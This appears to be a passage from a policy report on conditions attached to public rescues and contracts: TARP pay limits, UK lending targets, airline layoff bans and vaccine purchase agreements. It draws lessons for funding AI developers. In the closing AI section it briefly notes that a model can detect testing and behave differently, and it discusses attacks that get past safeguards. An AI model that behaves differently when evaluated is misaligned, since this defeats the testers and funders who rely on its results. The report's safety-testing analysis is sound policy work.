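The best-known pay dispute of the rescue was over payments that the new conditions did not cover. AIG's Financial Products unit, whose losses had largely caused the company's collapse, had promised its staff retention awards before Congress tightened the rules. The stimulus law exempted bonuses owed under written contracts signed by 11 February 2009. In March 2009 AIG paid $168 million to around 400 employees of the unit, on top of nearly $56 million the previous December.

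Protesters visited executives' homes, and some employees received threats. Members of Congress introduced bills to tax the awards, and AIG asked everyone who received more than $100,000 to return half. Employees eventually repaid or gave up more than $45 million, according to SIGTARP, so voluntary repayment recovered only a fraction of the money even under intense public pressure.

Another $198 million was due in March 2010. Feinberg could not cancel it, and AIG was the only one of the seven companies that refused to renegotiate its old cash awards. Instead, for 2009 he froze the salaries of five senior employees of the unit at 2007 levels and gave them no stock. For 2010 he kept cash salaries low but approved more than $3 million of stock salary each for four people in the unit, who were also due retention payments. Robert Benmosche, AIG's chief executive, told SIGTARP that the company had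 succeeded in keeping all the retention payments and that the penalty was very low salaries.

Congress also told the Special Master to seek repayment of earlier awards at any TARP recipient if they were "contrary to the public interest". Feinberg called $1.7 billion of these awards "disfavored", but he concluded that none were contrary to the public interest and recovered nothing. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought the distinction might strike the public as excessively legalistic.

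The government had its best chance to limit AIG's bonuses in September 2008, when the company needed an $85 billion credit line to survive. It could have asked for a list of promised bonuses and made the credit conditional on renegotiating them. Funders likewise have their best chance to deal with any contract that could defeat their conditions before they commit the money. For example, a frontier developer may already have promised a customer early access to a model, and a funder that wants the model tested first needs to know about that promise before it signs.

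### Side effects

The companies predicted that executives would leave. Feinberg replied that 88 of 104, or 85 percent, had stayed from 2009 to 2010. SIGTARP gave the figure little weight because it excluded Bank of America and Citigroup, as well as anyone who left before the first decisions. Excluding the early departures matters most at AIG, where only 13 of the original top 25 were still there when Feinberg set their pay. Eight of them remained in 2010, which is 62 percent of the executives in his office's data but 32 percent of the original group. AIG had collapsed and crowds were picketing its executives' homes, so the pay limits can't explain all or perhaps even most of the departures. At Chrysler, GM and Ally, more than 90 percent stayed.

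Retention figures also exclude people who never applied. A GM executive said that some candidates for chief financial officer had declined interviews because of the pay rules. Kevin Murphy, an economist who advised the Special Master, called the restrictions value-destroying and suggested that even median pay might be too little to attract executives to a troubled company. These claims are plausible but rest on interviews and testimony rather than a comparison with similar companies that were not subject to the limits.

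There is better evidence that pay changed form. Some Citigroup employees had earned salaries of about $200,000 and large cash bonuses. When the bonuses became illegal, the office raised their cash salaries to keep them from leaving. The $500,000 guideline also became something of a target for salaries. GM officials described salaries set at $495,000, $490,000 and $485,000, and 25 of the 69 employees under the office received exactly $500,000 in 2012.

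Moving executive pay into stock could encourage risk-taking at the weakest companies, even though the rule was meant to discourage it. The Congressional Oversight Panel pointed out that when a company's shares are nearly worthless, an executive who holds them has little to lose from a gamble and a lot to gain. Citigroup got around the pay limits at Phibro, its commodities trading unit, whose chief was due a large cash bonus. It agreed to sell the unit to a company that had taken no public money.

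The limits had little effect on pay once companies left the programme, and some banks left partly to escape them. Bank of America dropped the $500,000 limit and gave four executives $35.7 million in long-term awards, compared with $19.3 million in restricted stock for its whole top group under Feinberg. Feinberg answered "No" when asked whether the seven companies would keep his practices once they were free to choose.

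### Fixed limits in the pandemic programmes

The CARES Act of March 2020 used a more mechanical rule to cap pay at airlines that accepted payroll support. Anyone who had earned more than $425,000 in 2019 could receive no more than their 2019 total in any 12 months. For people who had earned more than $3 million, the cap was $3 million plus half of the excess, so an executive who earned $11 million in 2019 could receive at most $7 million ($3 million plus half of $8 million). Severance could not exceed twice the 2019 total. Because the formula uses only each person's pay from before the crisis, an airline cannot raise the cap by choosing a better-paid group of peers.

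Later rounds of support extended the Act's ban on dividends and share buybacks by a year, to September 2022, and the pay limits to April 2023. For companies that took loans, the limits ran for a year after repayment, so a borrower could not escape them by repaying early, as the TARP banks had done. Southwest was the first large US airline to resume its dividend, in December 2022, a little over two months after the last ban ended.

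The European Union tied its limits to repayment instead. Under the European Commission's state-aid rules of May 2020, a company that took capital from its government could not pay dividends or buy back shares from other investors until it had repaid all of that capital. Until it had repaid at least 75 percent, it could not pay its managers bonuses or more than their fixed pay at the end of 2019. Lufthansa came under these rules in June 2020, when Germany agreed to a €9 billion rescue that included about €6 billion of capital. The airline raised money from shareholders in autumn 2021 and repaid the last of the government's non-share capital that November. The government sold its remaining shares in September 2022, and Lufthansa did not pay another dividend until 2024.

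Companies complied with the payout bans in both cases, but the bans probably changed little at first, because an airline with almost no passengers has good reason to keep its cash anyway. They were more likely to matter in 2022, when travel had recovered and shareholders could expect payouts. The effect of the pay limits is harder to judge, because a company can promise a bonus while the limits apply and pay it afterwards. A careful clause would also restrict promises of later bonuses.

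### Why fixed limits are harder to erode

Comparing airlines with TARP companies is not a fair test on its own. The CARES Act let executives on less than $3 million keep their full 2019 pay, so they had less reason to contest the limits. Those limits also lasted about three years, while Ally was under the Special Master for about five. TARP itself provides better evidence, because the same office applied two kinds of rule to the same companies. The ban on new cash bonuses lasted because only Congress could change it. The $500,000 guideline weakened because each year a company could present its own evidence and ask for an exception from an official who also wanted it to do well.

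An end date probably helps too. Executives can wait out a cap if they know when it will expire, but those at GM and Ally faced limits that would last until the government sold its stakes, and nobody could predict when that would be. But with a fixed date, the company may recover sooner or later than the drafters expected, as Congress found when it had to extend the airline limits.

Fixed rules can also be wrong for a particular case. AIG needed a new chief executive in 2009, and Feinberg allowed Benmosche a $3 million cash salary. Under the European rule, a newcomer could earn no more than the lowest-paid manager's fixed pay at the end of 2019, which might have made that hire impossible. Safety requirements, like pay limits, should therefore include some power to grant exceptions. If a developer asks to postpone a required test, the agreement should already specify what evidence justifies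 a delay and when the exception ends, and the decision should belong to someone who isn't also responsible for the developer's commercial success.

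## Requiring companies to lend, keep staff or stay open

Unlike a payout limit, a requirement to lend, keep staff or stay open is meant to make a company do more of something, so the funder has to work out how much the company would have done anyway.

Suppose a bank plans to make £10 billion of new loans this year, and the government gives it £2 billion on the condition that it lends the money. The bank lends the government's £2 billion and £8 billion of its own, and keeps as cash the other £2 billion it had planned to lend. It has met the condition and can produce a loan agreement for every pound of public money, but it has lent no more than it would have without the funding.

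The government could instead require £12 billion of lending in total, but this works only if the bank would otherwise have lent £10 billion. If a rival's collapse would have raised its lending to £12 billion anyway, the clause again adds nothing. If a recession leaves enough sound borrowers for only £7 billion of loans, the bank will miss the target however hard it tries. The bank could also meet the target by renewing £2 billion of expiring loans for the same customers and counting them as new.

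### What American banks did with TARP money

The contracts for TARP's bank scheme set no lending target. They also did not require banks to keep the money separate or report how they used it, according to SIGTARP (2009). In February 2009 SIGTARP asked 360 of the banks how they had used the money, and all replied. Banks could name more than one use, and 83 percent cited lending, 43 percent a cushion against losses, 31 percent investments, 14 percent repaying debt and 4 percent buying other banks.

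SIGTARP did not verify the banks' answers, and most banks gave no figure for how much extra they had lent. Forty-four said they had kept the public money apart from their other funds, but their answers were similar to the other banks', so the Treasury would probably have learned little from separate accounts. Capital is also unusually hard to trace to particular loans. A healthy bank that receives $1 million of capital can borrow up to $10 million more to lend, so its lending may rise even if it puts the $1 million in government-backed bonds.

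SIGTARP wanted the Treasury to require banks to report regularly on how they used the money, including what they could not have done without it. The Treasury objected that even a traceable loan doesn't show that the money made a difference if the bank would have made the loan from other funds. SIGTARP replied that a family can't say which paycheck covered which bill, but it knows what it did with a large bonus. This is a fair answer on whether banks can say how they used the money, because a bank is likely to budget for a large sum of new capital. It is weaker on whether the money led to additional lending. The family might have made the same purchase without the bonus, and a bank that has just taken public money has good reason to tell an inspector that it went on lending.

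Nearly 30 percent of the banks said they would have lent less without TARP. Barofsky (2009), who led SIGTARP, told the Senate that lending had not increased as the Treasury intended, but that it would probably have fallen far more without the programme. He was right to compare lending with what it would have been without TARP, but his evidence was the same unverified survey.

Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, had a better way to estimate what banks would have done otherwise. They collected banks' applications for the money and compared the banks the government approved with those it denied, before and after the decision. They also used detailed data on mortgages and corporate loans to separate the banks' choices from changes in the number and quality of borrowers.

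The approved banks shifted toward riskier loans and securities rather than increasing the volume of their lending. The shift happened mostly within asset classes, such as mortgages, where the capital rules treat a riskier loan much like a safer one. The banks' capital ratios therefore improved while their risk of default rose. According to a presentation of *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, the TARP banks' average beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009.

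The comparison is imperfect because the government had reasons for approving some banks and not others, and following both groups over time removes only the differences that stay constant. The study also left out the largest banks. But a later study by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covered 1980 to 2014 and also found that bailouts encouraged risk-taking. A lending target alone would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse, because the easiest way to lend more is to accept weaker borrowers.

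### Lending targets for RBS and Lloyds

The British government did set lending targets. Its Asset Protection Scheme of 2009 offered to insure two large banks, RBS and Lloyds, against exceptional losses on their loans. In return, RBS promised to lend an extra £25 billion in the year from March 2009, and Lloyds £14 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The Asset Protection Scheme* (2010). The Treasury negotiated these targets from the banks' own lending plans at the end of 2008.

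Both banks beat their mortgage lending targets but fell far short of their business lending targets. The table combines the National Audit Office's figures with the first-year targets reported by The Independent.

| Business lending | RBS | Lloyds |
|---|---|---|
| First-year target, net of repayments | £16bn | £11bn |
| First-year result, net | –£6.2bn | £3bn |
| Shortfall | £22bn | £8bn |
| First-year lending, gross | £41bn | £38bn |
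| Second-year target, gross | £50bn | £44bn |

Net lending is new loans minus repayments. RBS made £41 billion of new business loans, but its net lending was minus £6.2 billion, which implies that customers repaid about £47 billion. Many of them were cutting their debts in a recession that turned out deeper than the Treasury had assumed. Larger firms were also replacing bank loans with money from investors, and businesses raised £42 billion that way in 2009, up from £8 billion in 2008.

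For the second year the Treasury switched to targets for gross lending, which ignores repayments. RBS's new target was 22 percent above its gross lending in the first year, and Lloyds's was 16 percent above. By September 2010 both banks said they were on course. The switch made some sense because a bank can decide whether to offer a loan but can't stop a customer from repaying one. But it also meant that a bank could meet its target while barely increasing the total that businesses had on loan. If RBS's customers had again repaid £47 billion, the bank could have met its £50 billion target while adding only £3 billion to that total. A gross target also makes relabelling easier, because a renewed loan can count as a new one.

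The Treasury's only formal sanction was to refuse to extend its guarantees of the banks' borrowing in the financial markets. It decided not to do so because the commitments were subject to market demand, and it judged that the banks had offered loans to sound businesses that didn't want them. But the National Audit Office cited the Bank of England's view that tight supply had probably been the main cause of weak lending since 2007. Banks would normally have cut their margins to attract borrowers if weak demand had been the main problem, but margins had risen. Nobody could measure precisely how much supply and demand had each contributed, so an exception for weak demand was always likely to excuse the banks.

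The Treasury considered five more sanctions for the second year: tying chief executives' pay to the targets, making the banks hand any shortfall to another lender, naming and shaming, restricting bids for government work, and fines. It dropped all of them. Any sanction had to be credible, legal and quick, without making it harder for the banks to raise money. That last requirement rules out most penalties a bank would fear. A fine on RBS would also have fallen mainly on taxpayers, who owned 84 percent of it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the lack of sanctions "not satisfactory", as the Birmingham Post reported, but left the Treasury to find workable ones.

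The Treasury had more success in making lending targets last longer. Lloyds paid £2.5 billion to leave the insurance scheme in November 2009 and had to accept a second year of targets.

### The airlines' ban on layoffs

The payroll agreements with US airlines had a simpler condition that banned layoffs, pay cuts and involuntary furloughs (unpaid leave). After the first ban ended on 30 September 2020, Congress renewed it twice with further funding, first to 31 March 2021 and then to 30 September 2021.

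Airlines' workforces still shrank while the ban was in force. According to CBO, they had the equivalent of 456,000 full-time employees in January 2020, 408,000 in June and 377,000 in December. Over the year about 50,000 people took early retirement or a buyout and 100,000 took unpaid leave. Delta's workforce was 42 percent smaller in May than in January. An airline could do this without breaching its agreement because the ban protected people from dismissal but did not fix the number of jobs.

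The separate loan programme did set a minimum staffing level. Until the end of September, borrowers had to keep at least 90 percent of the staff they had on 24 March 2020, but only "to the extent practicable". Few airlines took the loans.

When the first ban lapsed, airlines furloughed about 32,000 people, almost all at American and United, according to the travel blog One Mile at a Time's *US Airlines Will Recall Furloughed Workers In $15 Billion Aid Deal*. The timing is fairly good evidence that the ban had protected those jobs, but not proof, because the grants were running out at the same time. In late December Congress provided another round of support and required airlines to recall the furloughed workers. American's workforce, which had fallen 17 percent between January and November, ended the year down 7 percent.

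The Department of Transportation also required airlines to maintain a minimum service to the places each had served before the pandemic, with some exceptions, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Pandemic*. Cranky Flier's *Despite Mass Airline Layoffs Looming, the Feds Should Stop Funneling Money*, a post that opposed further aid, acknowledged that service had continued at every airport with few exceptions. When the requirement was about to end, American announced that it would stop flying to 15 cities in October, Good Morning America reported. The service requirement was probably the best drafted of the duties to act, because its baseline was a list of places and anyone with a timetable could check compliance.

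### Layoffs before signing

The payroll programme also covered contractors, such as companies that cook airline meals or handle baggage. The law gave an end date for the layoff ban but no start date, and the Treasury applied the ban to each company from the day that company signed its agreement. Congress had told the Treasury to begin paying within ten days, by 6 April 2020, but the first contractor did not sign until 15 May.

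*Unnecessary Costs* (2020), a report by the Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, counted 16,655 layoffs and furloughs at 15 contractors after applications opened but before the contractors signed their agreements. In June, a manager at Swissport, a ground-handling company, urged colleagues to cut staff quickly to avoid "unnecessary costs once the ink is on the paper". The report looked closely at four contractors.

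| Contractor | Support | Wait for agreement | Layoffs and furloughs while waiting | Workers recalled because of the money | When it expected the money to run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate Gourmet | $171m | 78 days | 7,160 | 900 | March or April 2021 |
| Swissport | $170m | 99 days | 3,873 | 0 | March 2021 |
| Flying Food Fare | $85m | 74 days | 3,037 | 0 | Second quarter of 2021 |
| G2 Secure Staff | $81m | 68 days | 0 | 0 | October 2020 |

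Some workers may be counted twice, first as furloughed and then as laid off. Many would have lost their jobs under any rules, since air travel had collapsed. But the rules made cutting staff more profitable than keeping them. The Treasury based each award on the company's 2019 payroll, did not reduce it for jobs already cut, and set no deadline for spending it. A contractor that dismissed half its workforce before signing could make the same grant last about twice as long. G2 furloughed nobody while it waited, because it wanted to respect the spirit of the law, and so would use up its money sooner.

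The Treasury answered that the law's formula left it no power to vary the awards. That may be right about the size of the grants, but it doesn't explain the start date, which the law had left open. Under pressure from Congress, four companies later agreed to stop further layoffs until they had spent the money, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

### Cost per job saved

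Published figures for the cost of each job range from about $41,000 to almost $470,000, mostly because they divide by different groups of workers.

The low figure comes from Nonprofit Quarterly, which divided the first round of payroll support among all the workers it covered, including caterers and cleaners. Cranky Flier divided the passenger airlines' $25 billion by their 453,000 employees and got $110,000 each at an annual rate. Both figures measure spending per worker, which would equal the cost per job saved only if every worker would otherwise have lost their job. They therefore almost certainly understate the cost per job saved.

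One Mile at a Time divided the $15 billion in the second round by the 32,000 people on furlough, which gives $468,750 for about four months of work by each person brought back. This estimate is more relevant because it counts only jobs that had actually been lost. It is probably too high, though, because it leaves out any new furloughs the money prevented at airlines such as Delta and Southwest, which had no furloughs that October.

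A proper estimate of the cost per job saved would divide the programme's net cost by the number of jobs that would have disappeared without it. CBO first put the net cost of the first round at $24 billion. Each job saved for six months would therefore have cost $80,000 if that round saved 300,000 jobs, or $240,000 if it saved 100,000. Nobody knows the true number, and CBO does not estimate it. CBO notes that several airlines raised more than $50 billion privately between March and September 2020, and that some of the benefit of the public money may have gone to shareholders and lenders. Airlines that could borrow on that scale might have kept many of their staff without the programme.

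### Drafting a duty to act

The agreement should state the baseline as a number, with a rule for changing it. The British lending targets were numbers, but when demand for loans fell, the Treasury had to judge whether the banks were to blame. A target could move with lending by similar banks outside the scheme, so that a bank would miss its target only if its lending did worse than theirs. This works less well when a scheme covers most of an industry, as the American airline scheme did.

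The duty to keep staff should begin no later than the day the company applies and last until it has spent the money. The funder can reduce the award for any jobs cut after the duty begins. Swissport applied on 3 April, and if its duty had begun then, it would have gained nothing by dismissing people before it signed. House Democrats proposed a similar rule for contractors in October 2020, under which the ban on job cuts would have started when the new law passed.

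The funder also has to choose what to measure, based on its goal. A ban on layoffs is enough to protect workers from dismissal. Keeping an industry ready for a recovery requires a minimum headcount, but that also limits buyouts that some workers would welcome. For banks, the funder could set a target for gross lending, excluding renewals, and require them to report net lending too. A duty to spend public compute on safety research would need an equally careful measure, since a developer could use that compute for safety work it had already planned and move its own chips to something else.

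Finally, the duty should cover affiliates and contractors, because a company can keep its own promise while its suppliers cut jobs. Before they applied for support, aviation contractors had reported 57,833 layoffs and furloughs, more than 17 times as many as the passenger airlines. Separate agreements for each company in a group also leave gaps. Swissport applied separately for six of its legal entities, and a seventh did not get an agreement until 17 September, 13 days before the ban ended. A single agreement with the parent company, using one headcount for the whole group, would have put all seven under the ban on the same day.

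## Paying for independently tested results in vaccine contracts

A funder that pays only for a finished result doesn't have to trace how the company spent the money. But it needs someone to judge whether the result is good enough, and a company that can cover its own costs until then. Operation Warp Speed had both in its agreement with Pfizer. Its contracts with the other five vaccine makers allowed payment before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

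### How the government bought vaccines

Operation Warp Speed combined development money, at-risk manufacturing and advance orders. By November 2020 the government had awarded an estimated $12.8 billion for development and an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO.

Five of the six production deals were "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard rules for federal contracts. Officials and companies negotiate each term from scratch, including accounting and patent rights. Officials said they chose this form largely for speed, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). The median time from solicitation to award was 54 days for six vaccine agreements, compared with nearly ten months for a sample of earlier Defense Department agreements. But those earlier agreements were also other transactions, so the emergency probably explains more of the speed than the legal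 form does.

The public could not easily see what the government had agreed to. The federal spending database showed $7.2 billion going to one management firm, which had passed nearly all of it to five drug companies. The health department released Pfizer's agreement only in November 2020, four months after signing, with many passages blacked out. Outside groups supplied some of the missing information. *Vaccine Contracts* (2023), a legal survey, relied on databases that two of these groups had compiled.

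### Pfizer's agreement step by step

Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020) sets out the terms of the agreement of 21 July 2020. It calls the manufacture of 100 million doses a "prototype project" because the Army's legal authority covered prototypes.

1. Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, paid for the research, the trials and the equipment.
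2. They planned a trial of about 30,000 people, half of whom would get a placebo, and would then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agreement did not set its own standard for a good vaccine. It cited guidance that the FDA had published in January 2017 and June 2020.
3. Pfizer promised "diligent efforts" to make 100 million doses and would deliver them once the FDA had authorised or approved the vaccine.
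4. Pfizer would bill the government monthly for the doses it had shipped. The government could not withhold payment for delivered doses unless the FDA withdrew its authorisation.
5. If the FDA had not authorised the vaccine by 31 October, the government could extend the agreement by up to 30 days at a time. If Pfizer abandoned the vaccine because of the safety or efficacy data, the government could end the agreement at no cost.

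The June guidance put the standard for efficacy in numbers. A vaccine had to prevent at least 50 percent of cases in its trial, and the statistical range around that estimate had to stay above 30 percent. When the two halves of a trial are the same size,

efficacy = 1 − (cases among the vaccinated ÷ cases among the placebo group).

Pfizer's trial recorded 8 Covid-19 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December 2020, and the government began to owe Pfizer for doses as they arrived.

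The FDA was not entirely independent of the buyer, because it belongs to the health department, which was buying the vaccine jointly with the Defense Department. The White House also wanted a vaccine before the November election. In October, over White House objections, the FDA published guidance asking companies to follow half their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose. Pfizer applied on 20 November, after the election. The FDA could resist the pressure because its authority came from statute, and neither party to the contract could overrule it.

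The payment term probably did not make the vaccine any safer, since Pfizer could not legally have sold it without the FDA's permission. It mainly determined who would lose money if the vaccine failed. Albert Bourla, the company's chief executive, said in a Pfizer announcement that it had begun clinical work and large-scale manufacturing "at our own risk". The government's order removed the separate risk that the company would make a good vaccine and have no buyer.

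Because it paid only for results, the government also accepted less supervision. Pfizer sent weekly production figures and copies of the FDA's formal responses, mostly in its own format, and promised to try to notify the government of anything likely to shift the schedule by a week or more. Officials told GAO that they had more insight into the other five companies, whose development they had helped fund. A buyer that owes nothing for a failed vaccine can still be harmed if it learns of the failure after other suppliers have sold their doses.

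### How Moderna's terms differed

Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed cash before its trials ended. The table compares its contract terms with Pfizer's, using figures from GAO and Army Contracting Command.

| Term | Pfizer, July 2020 | Moderna, August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Development money | None | $430m, from April 2020 |
| Price per dose, first 100 million | $19.50 | $12.25, plus $3 if authorised by 31 January 2021 |
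| When the government paid | After authorisation, as doses arrived | As Moderna met milestones, with no authorisation needed |
| If the vaccine failed | Government owed nothing | Government could end the contract, but might already have paid for several milestones |
| Further doses | Up to 500 million, if Pfizer accepted each order | Up to 400 million at $16.50, at the government's choice |
| Officials in the plants | No | Yes |

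Moderna received its authorisation on 18 December, in time for the bonus, so each dose cost $15.25. The development money adds $4.30 for each of the first 100 million doses, bringing the total to $19.55, almost exactly Pfizer's price. The match is partly a coincidence, since the development money also supported every later order. But it suggests that the early money did not make Moderna's vaccine much more expensive for the government. The government got a fixed price for later doses and the right to watch production in return for bearing the risk of failure.

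The other four companies also received milestone payments without needing an authorisation. By late March 2021 the FDA had authorised vaccines from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen, but not from AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi, whose production awards came to $4.6 billion. Defence officials had expected some failures and wanted enough doses even if one or more companies produced nothing. This was a sensible risk in 2020, when a few months' delay would have done far more harm than a wasted contract. The same risk would be harder to justify if the funder could wait for the result.

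### Weak terms on price and licensing

Critics thought the government had given up too much. NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* says Pfizer's contract had the narrowest taxpayer protections of any Warp Speed contract released by then. Pfizer kept all its inventions and data, and licensed the data to the government only for tasks such as distributing the doses. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told NPR that the government was "giving away the store". The health department, like the defence officials, replied that the government had not paid for Pfizer's research.

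That reply is reasonable for patents but weaker for price. A buyer spending $1.95 billion can ask for a limit on the price of later orders whether or not it paid for the research. Leaving out that limit did little immediate harm, since the Defense Department's next 200 million Pfizer doses cost $4 billion, about the same per dose as the first order. Officials told GAO that competition between several vaccines made price gouging unlikely.

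The best-known protection missing from Pfizer's agreement was march-in rights. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. March-in rights let the agency that paid for the research require the patent owner to license the invention to someone else, or grant the licence itself. The agency needs one of four grounds:

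- the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use
- the owner or its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need
- they are not meeting federal requirements for public use
- they have not kept, or never made, a required agreement to manufacture in the United States.

No agency has ever used the march-in power, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026). Agencies have received about a dozen petitions, mostly about the prices of drugs and other medical technologies, and rejected them all. One group of petitions concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. The health department rejected them in 2023, saying that patients could already get the drug and that the proceedings would take too long given the remaining life of the patents. Draft guidance from December 2023 would have let agencies consider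 price, but two years later it had no completion date. AIP reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, moved toward using the power against Harvard's patents in August 2025, but six months later GAO still found that no agency had used it.

Companies still seem to take march-in rights seriously. Knowledge Ecology International (2020), an advocacy group, obtained copies of four pandemic agreements that limited or removed either these rights or the government's free licence to use the inventions. Some agreements also dropped the duty to make products available to the public "on reasonable terms". Companies would hardly have bargained over rights they thought were worthless. But agencies have declined to use march-in rights for more than 40 years, so the threat of using them is a poor substitute for a price or a supply commitment in the contract itself.

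The Defense Department's fallback licence also had limits. It let another manufacturer take over production if a company stopped or went bankrupt, but not if the company had quality problems but kept trying, if the government just wanted more doses, or if the company raised its price. Officials doubted that teaching another manufacturer would be quicker than buying a rival vaccine.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, asks developers for more on access to vaccines. Its policy is that vaccines should go first to the people who need them, at prices they or their governments can afford. Many of its agreements include a "public health licence", which lets CEPI take the project to another manufacturer if the developer can't or won't supply the vaccine. CEPI adopted looser wording in 2018 after large drug companies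 objected to its first policy, and critics warned that it had given up too much. CEPI had less leverage over large companies than over small ones that needed its money.

### Protection from lawsuits

The government also accepted a condition from Pfizer. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) lets the health secretary protect companies from lawsuits over emergency medical products, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Pfizer's agreement confirmed that this protection applied and barred the government from using any of the doses without it or outside the United States. Injured people could apply to a federal compensation programme instead of suing.

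Pfizer owed nothing if it failed to get the vaccine authorised, or if deliveries were late for reasons outside its control. It was also largely shielded from lawsuits over injuries. It had good reason to want this protection, because among hundreds of millions of recipients, some would fall ill by coincidence after vaccination and might sue. But the shield also moved part of the cost of real injuries from the company to taxpayers and the injured, and removed one of the company's reasons to be careful. That was tolerable because the FDA was checking the vaccine and the factories. If a frontier developer asks for similar protection, the funder should first ask who would check the developer's work.

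### The European Union's dispute with AstraZeneca

The European Commission ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca in August 2020 on behalf of the EU's member states. The company promised "best reasonable efforts" to deliver them between December and June, with 180 million due in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2021). The contract defined those efforts as what a company of similar size and resources would do, given the urgent need for a vaccine. The definition set no numerical threshold, and no outside body was responsible for applying it as deliveries fell behind.

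AstraZeneca delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses due in the first quarter (Medical Xpress, *Court order on AstraZeneca falls short of EU demand*, 2021). The shortfall slowed vaccination across the EU, which had expected more doses from AstraZeneca than from any other supplier. The Commission accused the company of favouring Britain and sued it in a Brussels court. According to DW, AstraZeneca's lawyer replied that the company had promised to make efforts to deliver the doses, not to deliver a set number.

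On 18 June 2021 the court found that AstraZeneca had broken the contract. The company regarded its British factories as part of a separate British supply chain and had not used them for EU orders. Agence Europe's *Court recognises AstraZeneca's violations of advance purchase agreement with European Commission* reports that the court found breaches of the efforts clause and of a warranty. In the warranty, the company had assured the EU that it had no conflicting commitments. The efforts clause therefore had some value, but the Commission's case depended heavily on more specific facts about factories and other customers.

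The court's order gave the Commission much less than it wanted.

| | What the Commission sought | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Total deliveries | About 120 million doses by the end of June | 80.2 million by 27 September |
| Penalty | €10 per missing dose per day | €10 per missing dose |

For a million doses that arrived 30 days late, AstraZeneca would have paid €300 million under the Commission's version of the penalty and €10 million under the court's. Both sides claimed victory after the ruling. The company had already supplied 70 million doses by then, according to DW, so it had to supply only about 10 million more in three months.

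The Commission and AstraZeneca settled in September 2021. AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, on a dated schedule with price rebates for late deliveries. The Commission had needed these terms at the start. By the time it got them, the EU had turned to other vaccines, and the last doses were due nine months later than originally planned.

Pfizer's American agreement was no stricter about effort than the EU's contract with AstraZeneca. It called for "diligent efforts", which is just as vague, and its limits on Pfizer's liability were generous. The American buyer was protected because it paid nothing for undelivered doses and had ordered from five other companies. The EU had also ordered several vaccines, but it had paid AstraZeneca part of the money in advance. A funder that has to accept an effort clause can still tie payments to results.

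### When the funder leaves

Funders can cancel these arrangements too. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for a vaccine against bird flu and other pandemic influenza. Moderna announced the cancellation alongside encouraging early trial results. In August the department began winding down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer make. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, but many vaccine scientists disputed this.

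These were newer projects, not Warp Speed orders, but Moderna's 2020 contract already let the government cancel for its own convenience. Such a clause protects taxpayers from paying for something they no longer need, but it also makes a promise of payment worth less. If a developer sees a one-in-five chance that the next administration will cancel a $100 million award before the test, the award is worth about $80 million to it, and it will agree only to less demanding conditions. A funder could offset this by promising to pay for a result that a company achieves before any cancellation.

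### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI funding agreement could copy Pfizer's payment term by withholding money or compute until an independent tester confirms a safety result. The vaccine contracts could rely on a regulator, an agreed trial design and an outcome that researchers could count, which AI safety testing has only in part.

Developers do not need a US regulator's authorisation to release a frontier model. Government institutes test some models, but largely by agreement with the developers. A funding condition would therefore add more than it did in Pfizer's case, where the law already required the FDA's permission. It would also be harder to write, because the funding agreement itself would have to name a tester, give it access to the model and stop either party from replacing the tester over unwelcome results.

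Vaccine-style trial designs suit some AI questions well. To learn whether a model helps amateurs with a dangerous laboratory task, researchers can give it to a random half of the participants, give the rest only ordinary internet access, and compare the two groups' success. But there is no settled protocol that sets in advance how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, which tools it may use, or what result counts as a failure. Unlike a vaccine, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A developer can also change a model soon after it passes, whereas the FDA authorised a particular product made by a particular process.

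The outcome measured in a vaccine trial is the hardest part to copy for AI. Covid was common enough that Pfizer's trial needed only 170 cases to show that the vaccine worked. The AI accidents that worry funders most are rare or have never happened, so testers have to count something else, such as how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Three thousand failed attacks therefore support a rate below about one in 1,000, but a model that receives a million such attempts a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

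Automated testing can produce millions of attempts for less than the cost of a vaccine trial, so running enough attempts is not the main obstacle. The formula also assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Viruses can evolve to evade a vaccine too, but attackers can deliberately use test reports to find weaknesses.

For now, payment on results seems best suited to narrow safety requirements. A funder could pay when an outside team has tried for a fixed number of weeks to steal a model and failed, or when a developer has detected and reported a staged incident within a set number of hours. Neither result would prove the model safe, but a tester could check whether the developer had achieved it. A promise of "reasonable efforts" to make a model safe would leave the funder arguing about the developer's conduct after something had gone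 wrong, much as the Commission did with AstraZeneca. Large developers could wait for payment until they pass the tests, as Pfizer did. University laboratories and small companies would probably need some of the money earlier, as Moderna did, and the funder would have to accept the risk that they later fail.

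## Keeping conditions in force for years in semiconductor subsidies

The Commerce Department signed most of its agreements with chip companies between September 2024 and January 2025, in the last months of the Biden administration. The Trump administration therefore had to enforce terms it had not written, on projects that would run as late as 2033. It renegotiated many of those terms, and it gave up Intel's remaining factory milestones in return for shares in the company. Conditions that Congress had written into law generally lasted better than those found only in contracts, but even the statutory conditions did not always last.

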